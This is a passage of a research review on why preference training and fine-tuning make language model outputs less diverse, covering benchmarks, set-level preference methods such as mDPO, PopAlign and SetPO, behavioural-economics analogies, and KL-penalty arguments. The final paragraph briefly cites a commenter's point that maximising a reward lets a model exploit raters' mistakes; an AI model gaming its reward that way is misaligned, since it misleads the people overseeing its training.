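The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have many valid answers, all known to the researchers. In one set of problems, the answers are causal diagrams that fit experimental data; in another, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above; and in a third, logical rules that fit observations. The score is the share of all valid answers that the trained model produced, averaged over five training runs.

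| Problem | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both methods included a KL penalty towards the original model. With more sampling, the model trained with standard GRPO soon produced few new answers, while the other model continued to produce them. The results also depended on the settings. On the causal problems, the scaled method scored 17.6% with groups of four responses and at best 43.9% with groups of 16.

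No human ratings were involved, and the method would be harder to use with them. Assigning probability in proportion to reward requires a meaningful zero, which a wrong answer provides but Bradley–Terry scores lack. For example, the better of two jokes gets 55% of the probability if their scores are 1.2 and 1, but 100% if their scores are 0.2 and 0, even though both pairs of scores predict the same votes. The method also has trouble with differences in wording. If no two of the 16 stories in a group match exactly, each has an estimated probability of one sixteenth, and dividing the rewards by it leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

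### How much of the loss comes from preferences?

The formula for $\pi^*$ shows that preference training can narrow a model's responses, but not how much of the observed narrowing it causes. Parikh's results for OLMo 3.1 suggest that supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, can reduce diversity too.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this in more detail with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which descend from one base model through three branches. Developers trained the Think branch to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct branch to answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The RL-Zero branch went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

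The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories. They removed the reasoning and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table shows how each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
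| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the loss of diversity in the Think branch came before training on any preference data, while DPO accounted for about a third of the loss in the Instruct branch. The figure for Instruct's fine-tuning is a net change from the base model, because that branch started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the diversity Think had lost.

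Karouzos and colleagues think the training examples explain much of the difference. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning generated by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Making the Think models answer without reasoning did not restore their diversity, so the reasoning format was not the cause. But the two branches also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of sources on its own.

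Even the drop at the DPO stage does not measure the effect of human ratings, because the preference data for Instruct included pairs judged by GPT models. The final stage used checkable rewards, which also do not come from raters. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of the diversity that the other branches lost consisted of wrong answers.

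The story-writing task shows that a model can do better in pairwise comparisons while its responses become less diverse. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity on this task but won only about half of its comparisons.

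Supervised fine-tuning does not have to make a model's responses less diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio of 1 means that the model is as diverse as the people. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two solutions were, some models started out more diverse than people and others less diverse, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

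They also prove that the gap between the two matching chances is at most the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of responses in the population that supplies the examples and $q$ is the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore give responses about as diverse as theirs. By the same reasoning, a model that closely imitates two repetitive models will be repetitive.

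More data helps in this case because the target itself is diverse, whereas in the two-joke example, more votes would leave the target just as lopsided.

The stages also affect one another, because the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model for preference training. Suppose fine-tuning changes an even split between the two jokes to 90% for $a$. If DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ then trains on votes that favor $a$ 55% of the time, the share of $a$ rises to 98.5%. The chance that two draws differ falls from 0.50 to 0.18 with fine-tuning and to 0.03 with DPO, so DPO removes 30% of the original diversity. Without the narrowing from fine-tuning, DPO on the same votes would remove 58%.

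Karouzos and colleagues similarly suggest that DPO did little in the Think branch because there was little diversity left to remove. The small drop at that stage therefore does not mean preference training would have little effect on a more varied model.

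## What do people choose when they judge whole sets?

Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a software engineer may not mind whether it shows a man or a woman, but may still prefer a set of ten pictures with five of each to one with ten men or ten women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, use this example to argue that people can have preferences between groups of responses even when they have none between the individual responses. Votes on single pictures would split evenly however many people voted, and a reward model fitted to those votes would score men and women equally. Training on those scores would not make a generator that shows men 94% of the time show more women.

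### Preferring a mixture of equals

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, seems to forbid this preference. The theory treats a person's options as lotteries over outcomes. One of its assumptions, the independence axiom, says that if someone is indifferent between lotteries $p$ and $q$, mixing each of them with the same third lottery $r$ leaves the person indifferent:

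$$p \sim q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\, r \;\sim\; \lambda q + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

The symbol $\sim$ stands for indifference, and $\lambda$ is the share of $p$ or $q$ in the mixture. Suppose $p$ always gives a picture of a man, $q$ and $r$ always give a picture of a woman, and $\lambda$ is one half. The left side is then a coin toss between a man and a woman, and the right side is always a woman. Anyone who is indifferent between the two pictures must therefore be indifferent between the coin toss and either picture, and so cannot prefer the toss. The earlier proof about mixtures holds for the same reason, since the average of a fixed score is an expected utility.

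The economist Peter Diamond objected to this consequence in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi's use of expected utility to judge social policies. In Diamond's example, one policy benefits the first of two people for certain, while another tosses a fair coin to decide which of them benefits. If both people count equally, the policies are equally good by expected utility. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second person a chance.

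Mark Machina, also an economist, retold the problem as a family story in 1989. A mother has two children and one treat that she cannot divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to one of them. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then reminds her that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she went by that preference alone, she would have to keep tossing for as long as he lost. She can reply that he has already had his chance, because to her, giving her daughter the treat after a fair toss is different from giving it without one.

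Her reply suggests reconciling such preferences with the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. With pictures, the fuller description can be the whole set. Suppose a generator makes two pictures, and a person values a mixed-gender pair at 1 and a same-gender pair at 0.

| How the generator chooses | Two men | One of each | Two women | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a man | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
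| Always a woman | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| One coin toss for both pictures | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each picture | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

The single toss is exactly as good as "always a man" and "always a woman", as the independence axiom requires. Separate tosses can produce a pair with one man and one woman, which neither of those options ever does. They are therefore not a mixture of the two options, and the axiom allows a person to prefer them. Someone who saw only one picture could not tell the single toss from the separate ones.

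The drawback of this solution is that if an outcome can include anything a person cares about, the axiom no longer rules out any preference. This objection is weaker when the outcome is the set of responses, because a rater can look at a set and a program can count what is in it. Suppose a generator shows women with probability $p$, independently each time, and a pair scores 1 if its two draws differ and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. A fixed score for pairs can therefore measure diversity, although a fixed score for single responses cannot.

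The mother, however, has only one treat to give, so she has no set to judge and cares instead about each child's chance of getting it. A service that tossed a single coin to decide whether all users saw only men or only women would give both genders an equal chance, as she and Diamond wanted, but its results would still have no variety.

### Choosing one at a time and choosing together

*The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments, with 3,509 participants, on whether people choose differently when they fill several places together. In each experiment, some participants made a single choice, and others made a set of choices from the same candidates.

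In the first experiment, participants imagined hiring for five jobs at a technology company. Each job had three candidates, at least two of them men. Any woman among the candidates had moderate experience, so hiring her meant passing over a man with more. The table shows how often participants in each experiment chose a woman.

| Experiment | Participants | One choice | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
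| Technology jobs | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology jobs, then a question about diversity | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Technology jobs, no mention of diversity | 1,038 (with next row) | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Technology jobs at a company that "strongly values diversity" | | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| One role in a real business competition | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% |
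| Speakers for a real conference | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

In the first experiment, separate choices would have put about one woman on every three five-person teams, while people who chose whole teams hired nearly one woman per team. The effect was largest in the business competition, where teams had three members and only the leader's role had a female candidate. Separate choices would have left 79% of those teams without a woman, compared with 54% when participants picked the whole team. These participants would earn a dollar if their team won. The evidence is weaker in two experiments. The difference for authors was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$), and the difference in the third experiment just missed the usual threshold ($p = 0.054$).

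The experiment on choosing authors rules out the alternative explanation that people who choose a set include weaker candidates from lower down their list. Everyone ranked 25 authors in their head. Some then named their top five, while others named only the author at one rank, from first to fifth, that the researchers picked at random. The two groups' answers should therefore have had the same average quality. In another check, Chang and colleagues swapped the genders of the job candidates so that men were in the minority. People who chose one at a time then hired fewer men, which suggests that the effect concerns diversity rather than a wish to hire women.

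The researchers think this happens because people consider diversity less when they make a single choice. Participants later rated how much they had considered diversity on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who hired one person averaged 3.32, and those who hired a team averaged 4.03. This difference statistically accounted for the gap in hiring. Telling participants that the company valued diversity raised the share of women among single choices to almost the same level as in whole sets.

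Participants who filled only one job still compared three candidates side by side, much as a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. They could see the candidates for that job, but not who would fill the other jobs.

But hiring is only an analogy for rating a language model. Team members work together, while two responses to the same prompt usually go to users who never meet. The participants also built their own sets, whereas a rater would judge sets that a model produced.

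Choosing whole sets does not increase every kind of variety, either. Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli (2023), in *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire*, looked for the same effect with older candidates for technology jobs. Choosing a team together increased the hiring of older people in two of five experiments, but there was no effect when all five, with 4,096 participants in total, were combined. Participants hired more older people when those candidates were better qualified or when the company announced that it wanted more of them, but choosing a whole team added nothing in either case. Jolles and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the person choosing finding the characteristic neither too undesirable nor too desirable. By analogy, a rater who reads ten stories together might object to ten identical plots but not to ten heroines called Elara.

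### Choosing more variety than people later want

People who choose a whole set at once can also ask for too much variety. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson (1990), students received a snack at each of three weekly meetings. Some chose a snack each week, and others chose all three at the first meeting. Those who chose weekly were significantly more likely to take the same snack every time. Simonson assigned students to the two groups at random, so the weekly choices are a reasonable guide to what the other students would have wanted each week. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein (1995) named this pattern "diversification bias".

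One proposed cause is that people overestimate how quickly they will tire of something. Suppose a student rates her favourite snack at 10 points and two others at 8 and 7. If she eats one snack a week, she never tires of the favourite, so three of them are worth 30 points and one of each is worth 25. If she ate all three in one afternoon, the second and third servings of her favourite might be worth only 6 and 3, for a total of 19, while one of each would still be worth 25. A student who chooses all three weekly snacks at once may judge them as if she would eat them in one afternoon, and so pick one of each.

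Choosing variety in advance can be reasonable for people who are unsure what they will want in two weeks or have never tried the snacks, since it keeps them from being stuck with three of the same one. We can't tell from the difference between the two groups how much of the variety came from this caution and how much from wrong predictions of what people would want.

A rater who sees ten coffee jokes on one screen is in a similar position to the student who chooses three snacks at once. Even the best joke is tedious the tenth time the rater reads it, but a user who asks for a joke twice a year might be happy to hear it again. The rater's judgment of the set would then partly reflect having to read it in one sitting.

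### Can people see how diverse a set of texts is?

Diversity can only influence a rater who notices it. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* describes a test with sets of texts that the researchers knew to be varied or repetitive. For a varied set, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. For a repetitive set, they picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. One prompt was a question about what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes, and a repetitive set contained five ways of answering "not much". Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged ten ratings per set.

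They then tested how well a single cut-off on this average separated the varied sets from the repetitive ones. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they ran the same test on automatic measures, including the share of distinct word sequences in a set.

| Task | Human ratings | Best automatic measure | Distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 95% | 90% | 77% |
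| Replies to Reddit comments | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Sentences completed from three words | 89% | 82% | 68% |

People did better than every automatic measure on all three tasks, though only slightly on the Reddit replies. The automatic measures date from 2020, and a current language model might do better. In another test, the researchers generated sets of ten responses at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The share of distinct word sequences followed the temperature more closely than people's ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording, which people apparently notice less than the content.

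For the Reddit replies, people's ratings also correlated more strongly with temperature when they judged the set as a whole. The correlation was 0.81 for whole sets and 0.74 when workers judged how similar the responses were two at a time, as in the similarity labels discussed earlier. Judging pairs also cost about three times as much.

In a pilot study, graduate students found it hard to judge sets of more than ten responses, which limits how subtle a loss of diversity people could detect. They also gave varied sets low diversity scores if the responses were bad. The researchers therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Without such a precaution, a set of ten clumsy but different jokes could lose points for both quality and diversity.

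The researchers asked these workers to rate diversity, so their ratings show that people can recognise variety in content, but not how much quality they would give up to get it.

### Training on preferences between sets

A developer who has preferences between sets still needs a way to train on them. Wang and colleagues adapt DPO. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses $\beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which rises as the trained model becomes more likely to give response $y$ than the reference model was. Multi-sample DPO (mDPO) averages this score over each group of responses:

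$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\bar s(G_w) - \bar s(G_l)\big), \qquad \bar s(G) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in G} \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$G_w$ is the preferred group, $G_l$ is the rejected group, $k$ is the number of responses in each, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by widening the gap between the two averages. With one response in each group, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary DPO loss. A related method, mIPO, trains toward a fixed gap, whereas mDPO keeps widening it.

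For their diversity experiments, Wang and colleagues built the preferred groups themselves. To train Llama 3 8B to give random numbers, they made about 3,000 pairs of groups, drawing the preferred numbers from an even distribution and the rejected ones from an uneven distribution. For more than 8,000 story prompts, they had Llama 3 8B write the preferred group in five specified genres, such as mystery and horror, and the older Llama 2 7B write the rejected group without being told a genre. For pictures of people at work, each preferred group had one picture for every combination of two genders and three races, and the rejected pictures came from the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

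On new requests for random numbers, mDPO gave a more even distribution than DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO beat its single-response version 95% of the time. For pictures of occupations that were not in the training data, the researchers measured the chance that the people in two pictures of the same occupation differed in gender or race.

| Model | Differ in gender | Differ in race |
|---|---|---|
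| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred pictures | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation had the same gender split, these figures would correspond to about 94 to 6 for the original model and 77 to 23 after mDPO. An even split would score 0.5. Most of the improvement came from the data, since imitating the preferred pictures alone raised the figure from 0.110 to 0.318. Ordinary DPO compared single pictures, but it also increased variety because the researchers drew its preferred pictures from balanced groups. For stories, mDPO produced a more even mix of genres than DPO, and mIPO did the same relative to its single-response version.

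A drawback of averaging the scores is that a mixed pair can never score higher than both a pair of men and a pair of women. Its average is halfway between theirs, as in the earlier proof about mixtures. How varied the trained model becomes therefore depends on which sets the developer rejects.

Suppose every preferred pair has one man and one woman, and every rejected pair has two men. The gap between the averages is then half the difference between the woman's score and the man's. The loss keeps falling as the model shows more women, even after they become the majority. If half the rejected pairs instead had two women, the loss would be lowest when the two scores were equal. But equal scores mean the model has kept the reference model's proportions, so a generator that started at 94% men would stay there.

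In practice, training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, and adding other terms to the loss can help. In the random-number experiment, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred responses, because without it the model tended to name numbers outside the requested range. Imitation also moves the model's responses towards the proportions in the preferred groups.

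Comparing groups also has an advantage unrelated to diversity. If a developer always labels a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's, the label will be wrong for some pairs, but it is more often right for the averages of several responses. In a test of general quality, Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's responses as the preferred ones and Llama 3 8B's as the rejected ones, and training on groups beat training on single responses. When GPT-4o judged which response or group was better, groups had no advantage, except a slight one for groups of two. Better results from comparing groups are therefore not always evidence that the groups carried information about variety.

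### Building the sets that people would prefer

In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) set out to reduce gender and racial bias in the image generator SDXL. They built the preferred sets themselves instead of asking people to choose between sets from the generator, because SDXL rarely produces a balanced set. Of 100 pictures it made for the prompt "doctor", only six showed women, and of 100 for "engineer", none did. At the rate for doctors, only about one in 7,000 sets of ten pictures would contain exactly five women, so raters would almost never see a balanced set they could choose.

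The researchers therefore added identities to 300 prompts, for example "Asian male engineer". For each prompt, they used the resulting pictures as the preferred set and pictures from the original prompt as the rejected set. A program checked that each picture showed the intended identity, and the researchers dropped unclear cases, such as astronauts whose helmets hid their faces.

PopAlign starts with a loss for whole sets, then replaces it with an approximation that handles one picture at a time. Leaving out the details specific to image generators, training maximises the average of

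$$\ln \sigma\left(\gamma\, \beta' \left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \mu\right]\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is $+1$ if picture $y$ comes from a preferred set and $-1$ if it comes from a rejected one, $\beta'$ is a constant, and $\mu$ is a running average of the logarithm. Training makes pictures from preferred sets more likely and pictures from rejected sets less likely. The same picture of a male doctor could appear in both kinds of set. If men make up half of the preferred pictures and 94% of the rejected ones, training pushes pictures of men down more often than up, and pictures of women up more often than down. Each picture is marked only $+1$ or $-1$, and the information about variety is in how often each kind of picture gets each mark.

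Li and colleagues tested the result on 100 new prompts, with 100 pictures for each. They used a classifier to judge the gender and race of the people in the pictures, and measured how far the averages were from an ideal distribution. The table also gives an image quality score (HPS) from a program trained on human preferences.

| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
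| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred sets | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 |
| SDXL trained with DPO on single pictures | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 |
| The same, followed by PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 |

Training on preferences between single pictures greatly improved the quality score and reduced the gender discrepancy, but hardly changed the race discrepancy. PopAlign reduced both discrepancies, with little change in quality. When a prompt named a gender and race, 98.0% of PopAlign's pictures still matched it, compared with 99.8% of SDXL's.

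At the end of this study, three crowdworkers compared each pair of five-picture sets, one from SDXL and one from PopAlign. They generally found PopAlign's sets more diverse and fair, and the two models' sets about equal in quality. But they were following instructions to look at gender, race and other visible signs of identity. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a single sentence about diversity changed what people chose, so these answers don't show what the workers would have picked if asked only which set they liked better.

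Li and colleagues also propose a way for people to build balanced sets. A judge would start with a set from the generator, and a program would offer to replace one picture at a time. The judge would accept each replacement that made the set fairer and stop once it was balanced. This could cover kinds of variety that the classifier misses, such as non-binary genders. The researchers did not try it because qualified judges would have cost too much.

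### Scoring what each response adds to its group

A score for a whole set does not identify the responses that made it varied or repetitive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, address this by scoring each response according to how much the group's diversity would drop without it. They first measure the similarity between every two responses on a scale from 0 to 1. If $m(y)$ is the average similarity of response $y$ to the others in group $S$, the group's diversity is

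$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \ln\big(1 + m(y)\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of responses. Diversity is 0 if the responses have nothing in common, and $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$ if they are all the same. The score for response $y_i$ is then $s_i = D(S) - D(S \text{ without } y_i)$.

Suppose a model responds to the coffee prompt four times, telling joke $a$ three times and joke $b$ once, and any two jokes count as either identical or completely different. Each $a$ has an average similarity of $\tfrac23$ to the other three responses, and $b$ has 0, so the group's diversity is $-\tfrac34 \ln \tfrac53 \approx -0.38$. Removing $b$ leaves three identical jokes and lowers diversity to $-0.69$, while removing one $a$ raises it to $-0.27$. Joke $b$ therefore scores about $+0.31$ and each $a$ about $-0.11$. If the model had told $b$ three times and $a$ once, the scores would swap. Like the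 scores based on a model's own probabilities, these scores depend on how often the model tells each joke.

The method needs some variety within a group. If all four jokes are the same, removing one leaves the diversity at $-0.69$, so every joke scores 0, as it would if all four were different. A model that produces the same joke 90% of the time will produce six identical jokes in 53% of groups of six, and the scores from those groups would not push it to change.

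GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, calculates a value for each response from its reward. SetPO adds $\lambda s_i$ to that value, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts. A wrong answer can earn a positive score for being unusual, so $\lambda$ must not be too large. If the three $a$ responses were right and $b$ was wrong, $\lambda$ would have to be around 5 before training favoured $b$ over $a$.

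Li and colleagues tested SetPO on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, adding the diversity score to GRPO raised average accuracy on six problem sets from 47.2% to 52.8%. On Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, another Qwen model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems, up from 351. On those problems, it found an average of 3.5 different solutions, up from 2.3.

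This training used no human judgements. The similarities came from an embedding model, so responses counted as "different" when the model placed them far apart. Similarity labels from people could replace the model's similarities in the formula without changing the rest of the method.

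## When is less variety across responses no loss?

Losing variety does no harm when the lost responses are wrong, although SetPO and the other methods of training on sets of responses are based on the assumption that variety is worth having. For example, if a model used to get a sum right nine times out of ten and now gets it right every time, its responses have become less varied, but nothing is lost. Some of the diversity that Karouzos and colleagues saw disappear from Olmo 3 also consisted of wrong answers.

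### Counting only the good responses

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value unless the responses are also good. They draw $K$ responses to a prompt and calculate what they call effective semantic diversity:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{number of valid responses that differ in meaning}}{K}$$

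Suppose one model responds to the coffee prompt 32 times and produces eight good jokes, all different. Another produces 30 good jokes, but only 12 different ones. The first scores 0.25 (8/32) and the second 0.375 (12/32). The second model repeats itself more, but someone who reads all 32 responses gets four more different good jokes from it.

The researchers mainly tested programs, because software can check both validity and meaning. They adapted 108 programming-contest problems by removing the task and keeping only the input format, so that a model could write any function. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Even a function that always returns 1 would pass. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs for all the inputs.

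The researchers drew 32 programs per problem from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at different stages of training. The table gives each change as a number of standard deviations, a common way to express effect size.

| Comparison | Diversity of all programs, from embeddings | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to DPO | −2.37 | +1.10 |
| Base model to reinforcement learning | −2.12 | +1.54 |
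| Supervised fine-tuning to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 (not significant) |
| Supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning | −2.29 | +2.49 |

Preference training made the programs much more alike by the embedding measure, but it left more variety than before, or at least no less, by the measure that ignores broken programs. Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones among valid programs, but wrote enough additional valid programs to make up for it.

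That result depends on the number of draws. Suppose a base model writes a valid program 25% of the time, chosen evenly from 100 possibilities, and a trained model does so 95% of the time, chosen evenly from 20 of them. In 32 draws, the base model produces about 8 different valid programs on average and the trained model about 16. In 320 draws, the base model produces about 55 and the trained model all 20 of its programs. The trained model is better for someone who wants one working program, but a researcher who can generate thousands and discard the broken ones loses four fifths of the possibilities by using it.

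For stories, the researchers used 100 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini score both the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. The diversity score for a pair was

$$d(y, y') = V(y)\,V(y')\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(y,y')\big)$$

where $V$ is quality and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is similarity, both between 0 and 1. The next table shows the scores for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three ways of writing the prompt. Tulu 3 is a family of openly documented models trained from Llama 3.1.

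| Model | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Diversity with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-trained models have more effective diversity than fine-tuned models in creative writing too, but their raw scores don't clearly support this. The Tulu 3 models' stories became much better and much more alike, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Meta's preference-trained models scored below the corresponding base models in ten of twelve comparisons across sizes and prompts.

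Whether the changes cancel out also depends on the formula. The formula counts quality twice, so a model whose stories all score 0.5 and have nothing in common gets 0.25, the same as a model whose stories are all perfect but 75% alike. Readers might not consider those two models equally good. Raters who see one story at a time could supply the quality scores, but someone still has to compare stories to measure similarity.

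### One long answer in place of several short ones

A model can also give more similar responses because each one contains more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained to answer users. They used 434 short questions on contested topics and 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice, and drew five answers to each. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either.

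| Questions | Model | Similarity between answers | Average length | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topics | Base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| Contested topics | Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended | Base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |

The chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's, but also much longer. The researchers asked GPT-4, which had also rated helpfulness, whether each chat answer contained all the information in the base model's answers. Base answers with a lot of information that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. One was a block of computer data.

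The contested questions were all yes-or-no questions. The base model mostly took one side in each answer, but its five answers to the same question often disagreed. The chat model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different responses, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views. A user who asks once is better off with Overton pluralism, because a single response from the base model usually gives only one side.

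An answer that covers both sides can leave out how much support each has. One of the contested questions asks about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. If 95 out of 100 short answers are "no", together they show a lopsided split that a long answer presenting both sides can hide. A good long answer can mention that one side has far more support, but sorting answers into "yes", "no" and "both" does not show which answers mention it.

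Length does not explain all the similarity either. On contested topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike, with a similarity of 0.45. The researchers did not test how much information GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers covered.

Lake and colleagues studied questions, not jokes or stories, and their explanation fits creative requests much less well. A response can give five reasons for changing jobs, and the reader can weigh them together. Three plots about a heroine who keeps a lighthouse, runs a bakery or flies to Mars can't be combined into one story that replaces all three. The model could write three separate stories in one response, but the reader would have three times as much to read and might have wanted only one.

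Jokes are short enough that one response can list ten. If every user who asks for a coffee joke gets the same ten and picks one at random to tell a friend, two users will tell the same joke 10% of the time, just as with Model B. If everyone picks the first, they will all tell the same joke, as with Model A. Every user sees all ten jokes, but how much the jokes they tell vary depends on how they choose. By contrast, an answer that covers every important argument about a contested question can be identical for all users without any loss.

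### Should a model always give its best response?

If one response really is the best, a model should perhaps give it to everyone. For example, people want a navigation program to recommend the fastest route every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, disagree with applying this idea to language models. A post based on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, distinguishes a policy, which is supposed to choose the best action, from a generative model, which is supposed to represent a varied distribution of texts. Training for reward alone treats a language model as a policy. The post calls this a flaw in the objective, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text, $x^*$, were the best: "we still wouldn't want the LM to generate only x∗".

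In one of its examples, a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many texts qualify, and mentioning Paris twice earned no extra reward. The model still converged on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$, the best response distribution under a KL penalty, as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes what text is plausible before anyone has expressed a preference, and $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward. On this view, the KL penalty belongs in the objective because it makes the target a distribution rather than a single best text.

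The Bayesian interpretation does not determine how strong the evidence should be. In the two-joke example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 amounts to counting the same vote ten times. Both results follow Bayes' rule, but the one with $\beta = 0.1$ has much less variety.

One commenter on the post replied that a model should often converge to zero entropy, because "the optimal action is not random". When people draw several responses and combine them, the right goal is to solve the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. This goal produces variety because a near copy of a failed attempt helps little. The commenter saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten diverse samples, and recommended including diversity in the reward. Another commenter distinguished collapse onto a bad response from collapse onto the best one, and argued that the post had not explained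 what was wrong with the latter. This commenter wrote that anyone who considers diversity important should put it in the objective.

A small example shows how a goal can produce variety without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem. Method $a$ is the right one with probability 60% and method $b$ with probability 40%. With one attempt, the model should always use $a$. With two attempts in a row, it should try $a$ and then $b$, which is certain to succeed. But if two copies of the model work at the same time and cannot communicate, and each uses $a$ with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability

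$$0.6\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + 0.4\big[1-p^2\big] = 0.4 + 1.2p - p^2$$

The chance of success is highest at $p = 0.6$, where it is 76%, compared with 60% if both always use $a$. Variety helps because nobody knows which method will work, and the best strategy is the same probability matching that loses players money in the card game.

The post's author answered a similar objection by calling the disagreement philosophical. The original distribution may be only a means to an end for people who want a decision-maker, but people who want a model of a distribution over texts have reason to value it in itself. Another commenter defended staying close to the original distribution because, if people cannot give reliable feedback on complex tasks, maximising the reward will exploit their mistakes, and the KL penalty limits the damage.

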